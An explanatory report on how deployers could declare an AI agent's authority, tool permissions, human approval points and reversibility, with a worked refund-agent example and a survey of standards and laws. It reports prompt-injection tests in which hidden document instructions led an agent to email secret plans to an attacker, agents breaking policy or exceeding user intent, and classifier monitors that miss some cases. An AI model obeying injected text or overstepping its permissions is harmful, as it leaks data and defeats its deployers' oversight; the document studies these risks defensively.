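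The request for a card came from the ten interviews, so it is weak evidence of what companies in general want. The survey does support the emphasis on enforcement, since 80.2% of the executives rated safeguards that automatically block policy violations as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones did not set out to study customers, who might have asked for different fields. Both work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they recommend that such software generate the cards automatically. That would help keep the tool list accurate, but software can only collect the permissions an agent has, so someone still has to write down what the company intended the agent to do.

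Healthcare research suggests that people often leave this information out. In *AGENT-O*, Li and Tao (2026) developed an agent card for health-related agents and used GPT-5.1 to score 279 papers for completeness. It rated the reporting of governance and safety as incomplete in 82.8% of the papers, architecture (which includes tools) in 84.6%, and system evaluation in only 25.8%. These were research papers rather than declarations by deployers, but a deployer working without a form may well make the same omissions.

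### How to word a permission

A precise permission states the tool, the operation, the data, the amount, the time limit, whose credentials the agent uses, and where the limits are enforced. Cedar specifies only who is acting, what operation they want, through which gateway, and under what conditions. In one example from AWS, a user called "refund-agent" may process refunds of less than $500.

The operations an agent can perform matter more than the name of the product it uses. "The agent uses Stripe" could mean that it looks up payments, issues refunds or both. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that enforceable rules usually depend on a defined set of actions, such as the individual requests that a service accepts from other software. "Create a refund" is such an action, unlike "handle payments". The scope of the data needs to be just as specific, because "can read orders"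 might mean one customer's order or the shop's whole history.

An amount in a declaration needs a unit and a clear statement of whether the limit itself is allowed. AWS describes one sample rule as limiting refunds to "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500. A declaration copied from that description would be false, because software following the rule would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

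The record should also state whether the amount applies per refund, per order, per customer or per day. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, developers build a refund tool with a limit of just under $1,000. In testing, the gateway allows a $500 refund and denies one for $2,000. But the limit applies to each request separately, so an agent could still pay the $2,000 as two refunds of $700 and one of $600.

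Time limits can apply to the action or to the permission. "Within 30 days of delivery" restricts which refunds the agent may pay, while "until 31 March" sets when the permission expires, so someone must decide whether to renew it.

An agent often runs with the access of whoever created it, so deployers easily forget about its credentials. A governance professional in healthcare told Elsayed and Jones that when a colleague with access to protected health information (PHI) shares such an agent, "now I get access to the PHI by using that agent." If a manager at the shop set up the refund agent under a personal login, the agent might be able to change prices or export the customer list, even though nobody intended that. The record should therefore name the account the agent uses and list what else that account can do.

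### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction influences what an agent tries to do, while a limit in software determines what happens when it tries. Anthropic makes this distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, which explains that the software enforces permission rules, not the model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls controls that depend on a model "soft" because they aren't guaranteed to work, and calls fixed controls "hard".

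In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran a small open-weight model on simulated customer-service tasks, with the company's policy in its instructions. The agent broke the policy in 30.8% of its attempts to change something in the retail tasks and 66.3% in the airline tasks, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of a rule about customer confirmation. They then added a gate that checked each attempt against rules derived from the same policy, and violations fell to 6.9% in the retail tasks and 2.6% in the airline tasks.

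More capable models break rules too. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which newer models have since replaced, on the same benchmark. Each model attempted each task four times with the policy in its instructions and software checking its actions. The software blocked at least one action in 72 of 342 model-task pairs for retail and 33 of 150 for airlines. Blocking did not generally stop the agents from finishing their tasks. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and slightly on retail tasks.

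Sometimes an agent cannot follow an instruction because it lacks the necessary information. The refund agent could not obey "do not refund accounts under investigation" if the order records did not show which accounts those were. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents on such cases. Adding the rules to their instructions cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%, but the rate ranged from 25% to 85% depending on the model.

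An instruction is worth having, but a declaration should not present it as a limit. The statement "the agent cannot pay more than 100 euros" is true only if the payment software holds any refund above that amount. If the agent has only been instructed not to pay more, the declaration should describe that as an instruction.

Enforced limits can also be too strict. In an early stage of Yu and colleagues' work, a model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication. Another draft rule would have required customers' approval before the agent could check a flight's status. The researchers added automatic checks to catch such errors, but in a banking test, their gate still blocked payment of a genuine bill because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

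A gate also covers only the actions that pass through it. Palumbo and colleagues warn that their software cannot stop an agent that opens its own network connection. Yu and colleagues' gate controls tool calls but not what the agent says, so it could not stop the refund agent from promising a customer 500 euros by email. This matters because the Forum's definition of authority includes the power to make binding commitments where the organisation has explicitly granted it.

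### The refund agent's authority and tool lines

A hurried shop might write this:

> Authority: The agent handles refunds of up to 100 euros.
>
> Tools: Stripe, the order system and email.

Both lines are true but not very useful. A reader cannot tell from "handles" that the agent can refuse a claim. The limit could apply to each refund or to each order. The second line names products, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent only reads orders or also cancels them. Both lines also omit whose account the agent uses and what would happen if it tried to pay 5,000 euros.

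A better authority entry would be:

> The agent may pay or refuse a claim of up to 100 euros without staff approval. These payments may not exceed 100 euros in total on any order, or 35,000 euros a day across all orders. The agent prepares larger claims for staff to decide. It may cancel an order that has not been dispatched if the customer asks. It may not offer discounts or compensation, or do anything else not listed here. This authority ends on 31 March 2027 unless the head of customer service renews it.

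The daily cap prevents the worst case, in which the agent pays out about 92,000 euros in a day. If the 920 smaller claims averaged 30 euros, the agent would pay out at most 27,600 euros on a normal day, so it would rarely reach a cap of 35,000. The limit per order stops the agent from splitting a large refund into small ones.

The tool entry works better as a table:

| Operation | Data and limits | Credentials | What enforces the limits |
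|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Only the order in the claim | The agent's own account, with no access to prices or customer lists | The order system |
| Cancel an order | The same order, before dispatch, at the customer's request | The same account | The order system checks dispatch; only instructions require a request |
| Pay a refund | To the original payment method, within the limits above | A payment key that can only create refunds | The payment software holds refunds above 100 euros; a gateway counts the order and daily totals |
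| Send an email | Only to the address on the order | A customer-service mailbox that the agent cannot read | The mail software checks the address; only instructions govern the wording |

The table shows that two limits exist only in the agent's instructions. Disclosing this makes the shop look less careful than the short version did, but it shows a buyer or auditor where to test the agent. It also gives the shop a reason to fix the weakness, for example by restricting the agent to standard emails written by staff. A customer needs much less detail, and the first three sentences of the authority entry would probably be enough.

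### What two harmless tools can do together

A tool list can describe every tool accurately and still not show the dangers that come from combining them. For example, an agent can leak private files only if it can both read them and send information out, such as by email.

Palumbo and colleagues tested this combination with GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model. They asked the agent to summarise an outside document and email the summary. The document contained hidden instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an attacker. When the only defence was a warning in the agent's instructions, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. The plans never leaked under any of the three versions of software enforcement the researchers tried. One version blocked emails to outsiders once the agent had read both untrusted text and sensitive data, but still let it email an ordinary report to a colleague.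 Five trials are very few, and a newer model might have ignored the hidden instructions, but the tool list would have looked equally harmless either way.

The refund agent has the same two abilities, and every claim it reads is written by an outsider. A fraudster could write a claim that tricks the agent into looking up another customer's order and emailing out that customer's address. The limits in the table largely prevent this, because the agent can open only the order named in the claim and email only the address on that order. These limits depend on the order system checking that the claim and the order belong to the same person. The permissions to pay refunds and cancel orders also create a risk in combination, because the agent could refund an undelivered order without cancelling it, leaving the customer with both the money and the goods.

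Four tools can be paired in six ways and twenty tools in 190, so a deployer cannot describe every combination. Stating where data and money may go is easier. For example, the rule "The agent may send a customer's data only to that customer" covers every tool the deployer uses now and any it adds later.

Such a rule should not be broader than necessary. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks, Palumbo and colleagues tested a policy that blocked consequential actions once the agent had read anything untrusted. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.7% without the policy. A narrower policy, which checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its target came from, let the agent complete 62.5% and stopped attacks about as well. The broad policy would prevent the refund agent from paying any claim, since it must first read what the customer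 wrote.

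## Recording human approval points and reversibility

Under the refund agent's authority entry, staff decide claims above 100 euros. The approval and reversibility entries have to give customers the details the authority entry omits: which staff decide, what they look at, what happens to a claim that nobody opens, and what the shop can put right after a mistake.

### What "a human approves" has to specify

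An approval entry should name the action that requires approval, the approver, what the approver sees, how long the approver has to respond, and what happens if nobody answers. It should also state whether the approver is a person, a fixed rule or another model.

The trigger for human approval should be something software can test, such as "refunds above 100 euros". A trigger like "unusual refunds" could leave the agent to decide which of its own actions staff will see. The approver also needs the means to refuse, including access to the relevant records. A temporary worker who cannot open the order history can only trust the agent's summary.

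How well human approval works depends heavily on what the approver sees. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, then ask permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who sees only the last step.

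They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six safe and six unsafe requests. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The figure was 43.3% when the screen added the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also added the user's original instructions and a full log. A fourth screen organised the same facts around the combined effect of the steps, and the figure was 24.2%, though this last drop could be due to chance. The last two screens took people about twice as long as the short description, and people using them approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. For the shop, this suggests showing staff the customer's earlier refunds, since a repeat fraudster's claim may look honest on its own.

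An approval should cover one action and then expire. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) ties each approval to the exact tool and details that the approver saw, so an agent cannot use permission for a 150-euro refund to pay 180 euros.

Each approval point also needs a rule for what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. If silence counts as consent, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, actions go through unreviewed when reviewers are busy. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows a postponed decision to trigger a rollback when it times out, which returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and tries to reverse what it has done since. Refusing a refund claim because it timed out would punish the customer for the shop's delay, so passing it to a manager is fairer.

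### Eighty approvals a day

Suppose a careful decision takes three minutes, enough to read the claim, look at the photographs and check the customer's history. Eighty decisions a day then take four hours. If the shop allows only two hours, each claim gets 90 seconds. If sales double and staffing doesn't, careful decisions fill an eight-hour day. A manager could respond by letting staff hurry or by raising the agent's limit to 200 euros. Only the higher limit would appear in the declaration, although hurrying also weakens the check. One person working at the 16-second median that Hossain and colleagues recorded for the short description could clear all 80 claims in a little over 20 minutes.

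There is good evidence that frequent approvals become routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates do not prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. The second article also describes a controlled test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly see more prompts and so make up more of the later group. The testers also had less to lose than developers with their own code at risk.

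Developers describe the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 20.6% said they approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Bad prompts contribute to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 31 of the 290 reports it examined involved approval prompts that told the user too little. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

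### When a model approves instead

Anthropic responded by having a model do most of the approving. It launched auto mode for Claude Code on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*) and in August made it the default for new sessions on several paid plans. The agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without a check. Most riskier actions, such as system commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second model that judges whether the user authorised them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification cannot sway the decision.

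The classifier works in two passes, a quick one that flags suspicious actions and a slower one that re-examines them. Anthropic found that the two together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The 17% is about nine actions, so it is imprecise, but the real cases are the closest to everyday failures. The quick pass alone missed 6.6% of the real cases but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions.

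In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had mostly approved. Even allowing for Anthropic's interest in the result, this is strong evidence that a model can spot obvious dangers better than a distracted person. It is weaker evidence that a model can do better than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

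A declaration for an agent in auto mode could state that a classifier reviews the riskier actions, that a person takes over after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and that the program stops if no person is available. It should not claim that a person approves the agent's actions. If the shop let a model approve refunds, it could not rely on Anthropic's error rates, because deciding whether a vase arrived broken is a different task from judging a system command. A fixed rule would be more predictable, but it could only check facts such as the amount and the date.

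### Fewer approvals, and the ability to interrupt

Another way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask people less often and at better moments. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. Confining an agent to a sandbox, a closed workspace that limits the damage it can do, also reduces the need to ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure of 84% fewer approval prompts in Claude Code with sandboxing.

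People can also approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may find more to disagree with in a plan, but many evidently read it. Seeking approval only at the end is riskier, because an early error can spoil everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested the timing of confirmations on 48 people, who preferred to confirm intermediate steps, according to Salerno and colleagues.

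The shop could use a fixed rule to release refunds for goods that the warehouse has already scanned and found undamaged. If half of the 80 claims qualified, staff could spend six minutes on each of the other 40 in the same four hours.

Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. A second group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only 39.6%, because they mostly set the rules to "ask" and then said yes. For a third group, a model handled the routine actions and referred all seven overreaching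 ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Not all participants were assigned at random, but the results suggest that having an agent ask first is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

The shop could also monitor its approvers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and flagging low-quality approvals. The shop might flag any approval made in under ten seconds.

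Experienced users often replace advance approval with interruption. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic data in which new Claude Code users approved everything automatically about 20% of the time and the most experienced over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. This can be sensible when someone is watching and the agent is slow enough to stop. The refund agent settles nearly two small claims a minute over an eight-hour day. An employee who notices a wrong payment can prevent the next one, but the first has already gone out, so it matters whether the shop can get the money back.

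### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever is undoing the action must already be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state.

An email to a customer fails the last condition. Some office mail systems let a sender recall a message that a colleague has not opened, but once someone has read a message, the sender cannot undo that. If the refund agent wrongly tells a customer that a claim has failed, staff can send a correction, but by then the customer may have complained to the bank. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats such a correction as compensation rather than reversal, and proposes that software mark the effects it cannot reverse so that an undo button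 does not mislead anyone.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. All the examples here except the private draft are from the shop.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Reading an order | Act alone |
| R1: restorable | Putting back a saved state that no outsider has seen changed | Editing a private draft | Act, then notify |
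| R2: compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to reach an acceptable equivalent | Re-entering a cancelled order while the goods are in stock | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3: hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Getting back a mistaken refund | Ask every time |
| R4: irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending an email to a customer | Never act alone |

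The classes are useful for describing actions, but the suggested policies would be unworkable at the shop. Staff would have to approve every email and all 920 of the smaller refunds, and the refunds alone would take 46 hours a day at three minutes each. Most of the emails are harmless, even though nobody can take them back. Waghmare and Sufi themselves warn that reversibility does not replace a judgement of severity. The shop can reasonably let the agent make a 60-euro payment that is hard to recover, provided the shop discloses this in the declaration.

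Classifying an action also takes judgement. When Sufi, with AI assistance, rated 148 tools that already had draft classes, only 75 of the ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were higher. A declaration that gave only a class, such as "R2", would omit the assumptions behind it.

Whether an action is reversible can change with time and circumstances, so an action such as closing a browser tab has no fixed class. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but the version of Safari they tested did not. None of the three restored text from a richer editor.

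Restoring a backup to undo an agent's action can also erase later work. In another experiment, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also changes that someone had made afterwards. Merging the versions kept the later work when it was in a separate paragraph and left overlapping edits for a person to sort out. At the shop, restoring last night's copy of the order system would reverse the agent's wrong cancellations but delete every order placed since. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the affected data before each destructive action, which allows a narrower repair, but it acknowledges that this may not work for emails or requests to outside services.

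A deployer can sometimes make an action more reversible. If the shop held each refund for an hour, staff could cancel a mistaken one without contacting anyone, but honest customers would wait an hour longer for their money.

### When reversible steps add up

An action that is easy to reverse once may be impossible to reverse fully after an agent has repeated it hundreds of times. Suppose a fault makes the agent cancel 500 orders for the same coat. Staff could restore any one of them while the coat is in stock, but if other customers have since bought 300 of the coats on the shop's website, the shop can restore only 200 orders, even though each cancellation was reversible when the agent made it.

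*Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1 for a whole task. The ratio depends on the agent's tools and is known before the work starts. It might help a developer compare designs, but it would be the same whether a shop's agent cancelled one coat order or 500. A limit on how many orders the agent can cancel in an hour would protect the shop better.

Organisations can also lose the ability to return to working without an agent. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (2026) analyses an automated controller whose decisions shape the congestion data later used to adjust it, while people come to rely on it and oversee it less. Eventually, switching it off does not restore the original situation. If the shop's staff stop assessing small claims for two years, the shop may still be able to turn off the agent but will have nobody trained to handle the 920 claims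 that arrive the next morning.

### Varying the rules by environment

The same action can deserve different rules depending on where an agent performs it. Narasimha's scheme for agents that manage computing infrastructure distinguishes between development (where engineers build software), staging (a copy of the live system for testing), and production (the live system).

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
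|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose: draft a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the draft before it takes effect |
| Act: make a change | Automatic | Notify | Needs approval |
| Destructive: delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

Narasimha gives no measurements of how well the scheme works. The scheme's most useful idea is probably the "propose" row, because an agent that drafts a change can do nearly all the work while a person still decides whether to make it. The refund agent already handles large claims this way.

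The "act" row is too coarse for the shop because it would set the same rule for a 10-euro refund and a 10,000-euro one. The shop could let the agent do anything in a test copy with invented orders, and split the row by refund amount in the live system. A public declaration should describe the live system, because an approval rule that applies only during testing doesn't protect customers.

### The refund agent's approval and reversibility lines

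The shop's original approval entry was one sentence long. A fuller version would be:

> Approval: The customer-service team decides any refund that would take the total refunded on an order above 100 euros or the agent's payments for the day above 35,000 euros. They see the customer's message and photographs, the order, the customer's refunds over the past year, and the agent's recommendation. They handle about 80 claims a day and have four hours to do so. If nobody decides within two working days, the claim goes to the head of customer service, and the agent may neither pay nor refuse it. Each approval covers one payment and expires after 24 hours. Nobody approves smaller refunds, refusals of smaller claims, cancellations or emails in advance. A customer can ask staff to review a refusal within 30 days.

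A reader can use the staff hours to work out that each claim gets three minutes, though few deployers would think to include them. If the shop later cuts staff time to two hours, it will have to change the entry or leave it false.

A reversibility entry needs to state how an action can be undone, within what time, at what cost, and by whom. It should also list the effects that would remain afterward. MCP's destructive-tool hint has no room for these details. Salerno and colleagues recommend making reversibility clearer in permission systems, so the shop could show the same details to its approvers.

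| Action | How to undo it | Time window | Cost | Who can do it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | Ask the customer to return the money | None guaranteed | 15 minutes of staff time, plus the refund if the customer declines | Staff, with the customer's cooperation | The loss, if the customer keeps the money |
| Refuse a claim | Reopen it and pay | 30 days | The refund and 15 minutes of staff time | Staff, if the customer asks | The delay |
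| Cancel an order | Re-enter it at the original price | 24 hours, while the shop holds the goods | Delivery up to a day late | Staff | The customer may have bought elsewhere |
| Send an email | Send a correction | None, since nobody can recall the original | 5 minutes of staff time | Staff | The customer may have acted on it |

The 24-hour window for cancellations exists only because the shop now sets the goods aside for a day. Otherwise, the entry would have to read "while stocks last", and customers would not know how quickly they had to complain.

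The costs are for single mistakes. If a fault made one in ten of the smaller refunds wrong, staff would have to contact 92 customers for each day it went unnoticed, which is 23 hours of work. The shop could correct a day or two of these errors, but after a month it would probably write off the money.

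## What standards and laws ask for, and why most stop short

No major AI standard or law would require the shop to publish the entries it has just written, but several documents cover some or all of the same information. EU law will require the developers of some systems to describe human oversight, and Singapore's guidance for companies covers all four entries. Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, have fields for authority, approval or reversibility. Most of these provisions are voluntary, and the public would see very few of the resulting records.

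### General AI standards

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known AI standard that an organisation can be certified against. It covers how the organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and how staff assess risks. Its guidance suggests telling users when a system needs human oversight and how to override it, but an organisation may leave out a listed control if it justifies the omission. An auditor would check that the shop has a process for documenting its systems, but the shop could pass without recording that its agent is allowed to pay 100 euros.

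Two other ISO/IEC standards provide shared terms but do not require anyone to write a declaration. ISO/IEC 22989 contains the automation table discussed earlier, and ISO/IEC 12792, from 2025, classifies the information people may want about an AI system, such as its intended use.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, looks more promising because it covers the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal cases. At Level 3, a user can ask the system to explain what it has just done, which would help a customer whose claim the refund agent had refused. But the standard grades how well a system explains its behaviour, while a declaration sets out the limits on that behaviour, so an agent with unlimited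 spending power could still get a high grade.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations document their processes for human oversight and have a way to deactivate a system that misbehaves. It has no specific entry for an agent's tools or spending limits.

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026) lists three kinds of work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. The announcement doesn't include a format for declaring an agent's autonomy level or permissions. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects the initiative to cover ways to define and limit an agent's permissions, and describes a separate NIST project that may demonstrate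 existing access-control standards on agents. It also notes that NIST's voluntary frameworks often influence what buyers require from suppliers, so a NIST format could spread without a law.

SPDX, a format for listing what a piece of software contains, is unusual in having a field for autonomy. Version 3.0, released in 2024, lets a developer record whether an AI system can decide or act without human involvement. The field is optional, and the possible answers are yes, no and no assertion. The answer is yes for the refund agent, which settles 920 claims a day on its own, but it would also be yes for a robot vacuum cleaner, because the field doesn't record how much autonomy a system has.

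### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main documentation duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are AI systems built into certain regulated products, and stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but retail refunds are not a listed field.

Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions should cover the system's purpose, capabilities, limitations and human oversight measures. Under Article 14, human overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

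The Act comes closer than any other law or standard considered here to requiring an approval entry, but the developer can usually choose between having a person approve each decision and having someone monitor the system with a stop button. The Act fixes an approval point in only a few cases, such as remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The power to reverse an output also doesn't guarantee that its effects can be undone. A recruiter can overrule an agent's rejection of an applicant, but this doesn't help much if the employer has already hired someone else.

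Taylor Wessing explains that a developer must draw up a technical file to demonstrate compliance, and Annex IV lists what the file must contain. It must describe how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring a list of the system's tools. Regulators can request the file, but the public cannot.

Annex VIII sets out what goes into the EU's mostly public database of high-risk systems. A developer registering a stand-alone system generally has to provide its purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, and its instructions for use. Those instructions must describe oversight, so anyone will be able to read about it, except for systems used in areas such as policing and migration. For a recruitment agent, this would be close to a public declaration. But the entry describes the developer's product, and a private employer does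 not have to publish how it set up its own copy.

Some systems in the listed fields are exempt from the high-risk duties because their developers judge that they pose no significant risk. An agent that only schedules job interviews might qualify. Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that a 2026 amendment kept the duty to register such systems but reduced the information required. The public will therefore learn less about these systems than about those subject to the high-risk duties.

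The same amendment, which Cobalt identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required developers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The shop's customers should therefore learn that the refund agent handling their claims is an AI, but Article 50 does not require developers to tell them what the agent is allowed to decide.

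### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers more of a declaration's contents than any of these. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs, and tracking every agent's identity and permissions in a central system. It also recommends that a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments and outside communications, and that organisations consider whether an agent's actions are reversible when they assess its risks. It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

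In one of the framework's case studies, the software company Dayos uses these ideas to decide how much an agent may do with IT support requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings.

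Dayos considers everything in the first group fully reversible, including requests for access. An engineer can withdraw access in seconds, but if the agent gave it to the wrong person, nobody can undo what that person read in the meantime.

IMDA also recommends telling the people who deal with an agent which actions and decisions it is authorised to make, how it uses their data, and whom to contact if they are unhappy with a decision. Workday, which sells HR software, gives its users similar information in factsheets, which explain that its agents can review candidates against a job's requirements but cannot make hiring decisions. These factsheets are a working example of an authority entry. However, IMDA's list of what to tell people does not include which actions a person approves or which can be undone.

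The framework's terms are also a little imprecise. IMDA gives "authority" and "capabilities" as other names for an agent's action-space. The action-space depends on the agent's tools and permissions, so a description of it would omit any limit set only in the agent's instructions.

### The four entries compared

In this table, "required" means that anyone the instrument covers must record the information. "Optional" means that the instrument recommends recording it or has room for it. "Absent" means that the instrument has no specific entry for it, although it might fit under a general heading.

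| Instrument | Authority | Tool access | Approval points | Reversibility | Who sees the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Optional, purpose only | Absent | Optional | Absent | The organisation and its auditors, plus users for some of it |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | There is no record |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Optional, purpose only | Absent | Absent | Absent | Whoever the organisation chooses |
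| IEEE 7001 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Each of the five groups gets its own information |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Optional, purpose only | Absent | Optional | Absent | The organisation |
| NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative, at launch | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | There is no record |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Required, purpose only | Absent | Required, as oversight measures | Required, for outputs only | Deployers |
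| AI Act, Annex IV | Required, purpose only | Required, as links to other systems | Required, as oversight measures | Absent | Regulators |
| AI Act, Annex VIII | Required, purpose only | Absent | Required, through the attached instructions | Only through the attached instructions | The public, with exceptions |
| Singapore's framework | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional | People who use the agent see its authority; the rest is internal |
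| SPDX 3.0 | Absent, apart from the autonomy field | Absent | Absent | Absent | Whoever receives the software inventory |

Purpose is a poor substitute for authority. "Handles refund requests" would satisfy most of the cells marked "purpose only", whatever the agent's spending limit.

### A2A agent cards

Technical protocols are more likely to keep a record up to date, because software can generate and read it. Google introduced A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, in 2025, and it now belongs to the Linux Foundation. An agent publishes its A2A card at a standard web address so other agents can learn how to work with it. The card gives the agent's name, provider and version, the address for requests, the login methods it accepts, and a list of skills. Each skill has a name, a description and tags, and may include example requests.

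The shop's card might list a skill called "refund request" and note that the agent accepts text and photographs. A customer's agent could read the card, log in and submit a claim. But the card would not show that the shop's agent can refuse a claim on its own, or that staff decide claims above 100 euros. An A2A agent can report during a task that it needs more input, so the customer's agent might discover a pause when it happened, but the card has no field to warn of one in advance.

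A2A's designers deliberately left this information out. They want agents to cooperate without revealing their memory, plans or tools, which they argue protects security and trade secrets. This is a good reason to hide how the refund agent detects fraud, since fraudsters could use the details, but a much weaker reason to hide the agent's authority. A company can tell a supplier which manager may sign orders of up to 5,000 euros without revealing how that manager chooses suppliers. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that current protocols cannot establish who is legally responsible for an agent. A business partner would want to know this too, and it has little to do with the agent's internal workings.

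A2A does allow extensions to the card, so the shop could add its four entries today, but most agents would ignore them until other developers adopted the same extension.

### MCP's four hints

MCP, the protocol that links agents to tools, comes closer to describing risk. A program called a server offers the tools, and the agent's software, called the client, lists and calls them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server can limit the list to tools the caller's credentials permit, and it should notify subscribed clients when the list changes. Such a list could describe tool access more accurately than anything a person writes. But it covers only one server, and customers have no way to see it.

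A server can also attach annotations to each tool. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains the four true-or-false hints and their default values. Applied to the refund agent's tools, they would probably look like this:

| Hint | If the server gives no value | Read an order | Cancel an order | Pay a refund | Send an email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only: the tool changes nothing | False | True | False | False | False |
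| Destructive: the tool deletes or overwrites instead of adding | True | Not relevant | True | False | False |
| Idempotent: repeating the same call is safe | False | Not relevant | True | False | False |
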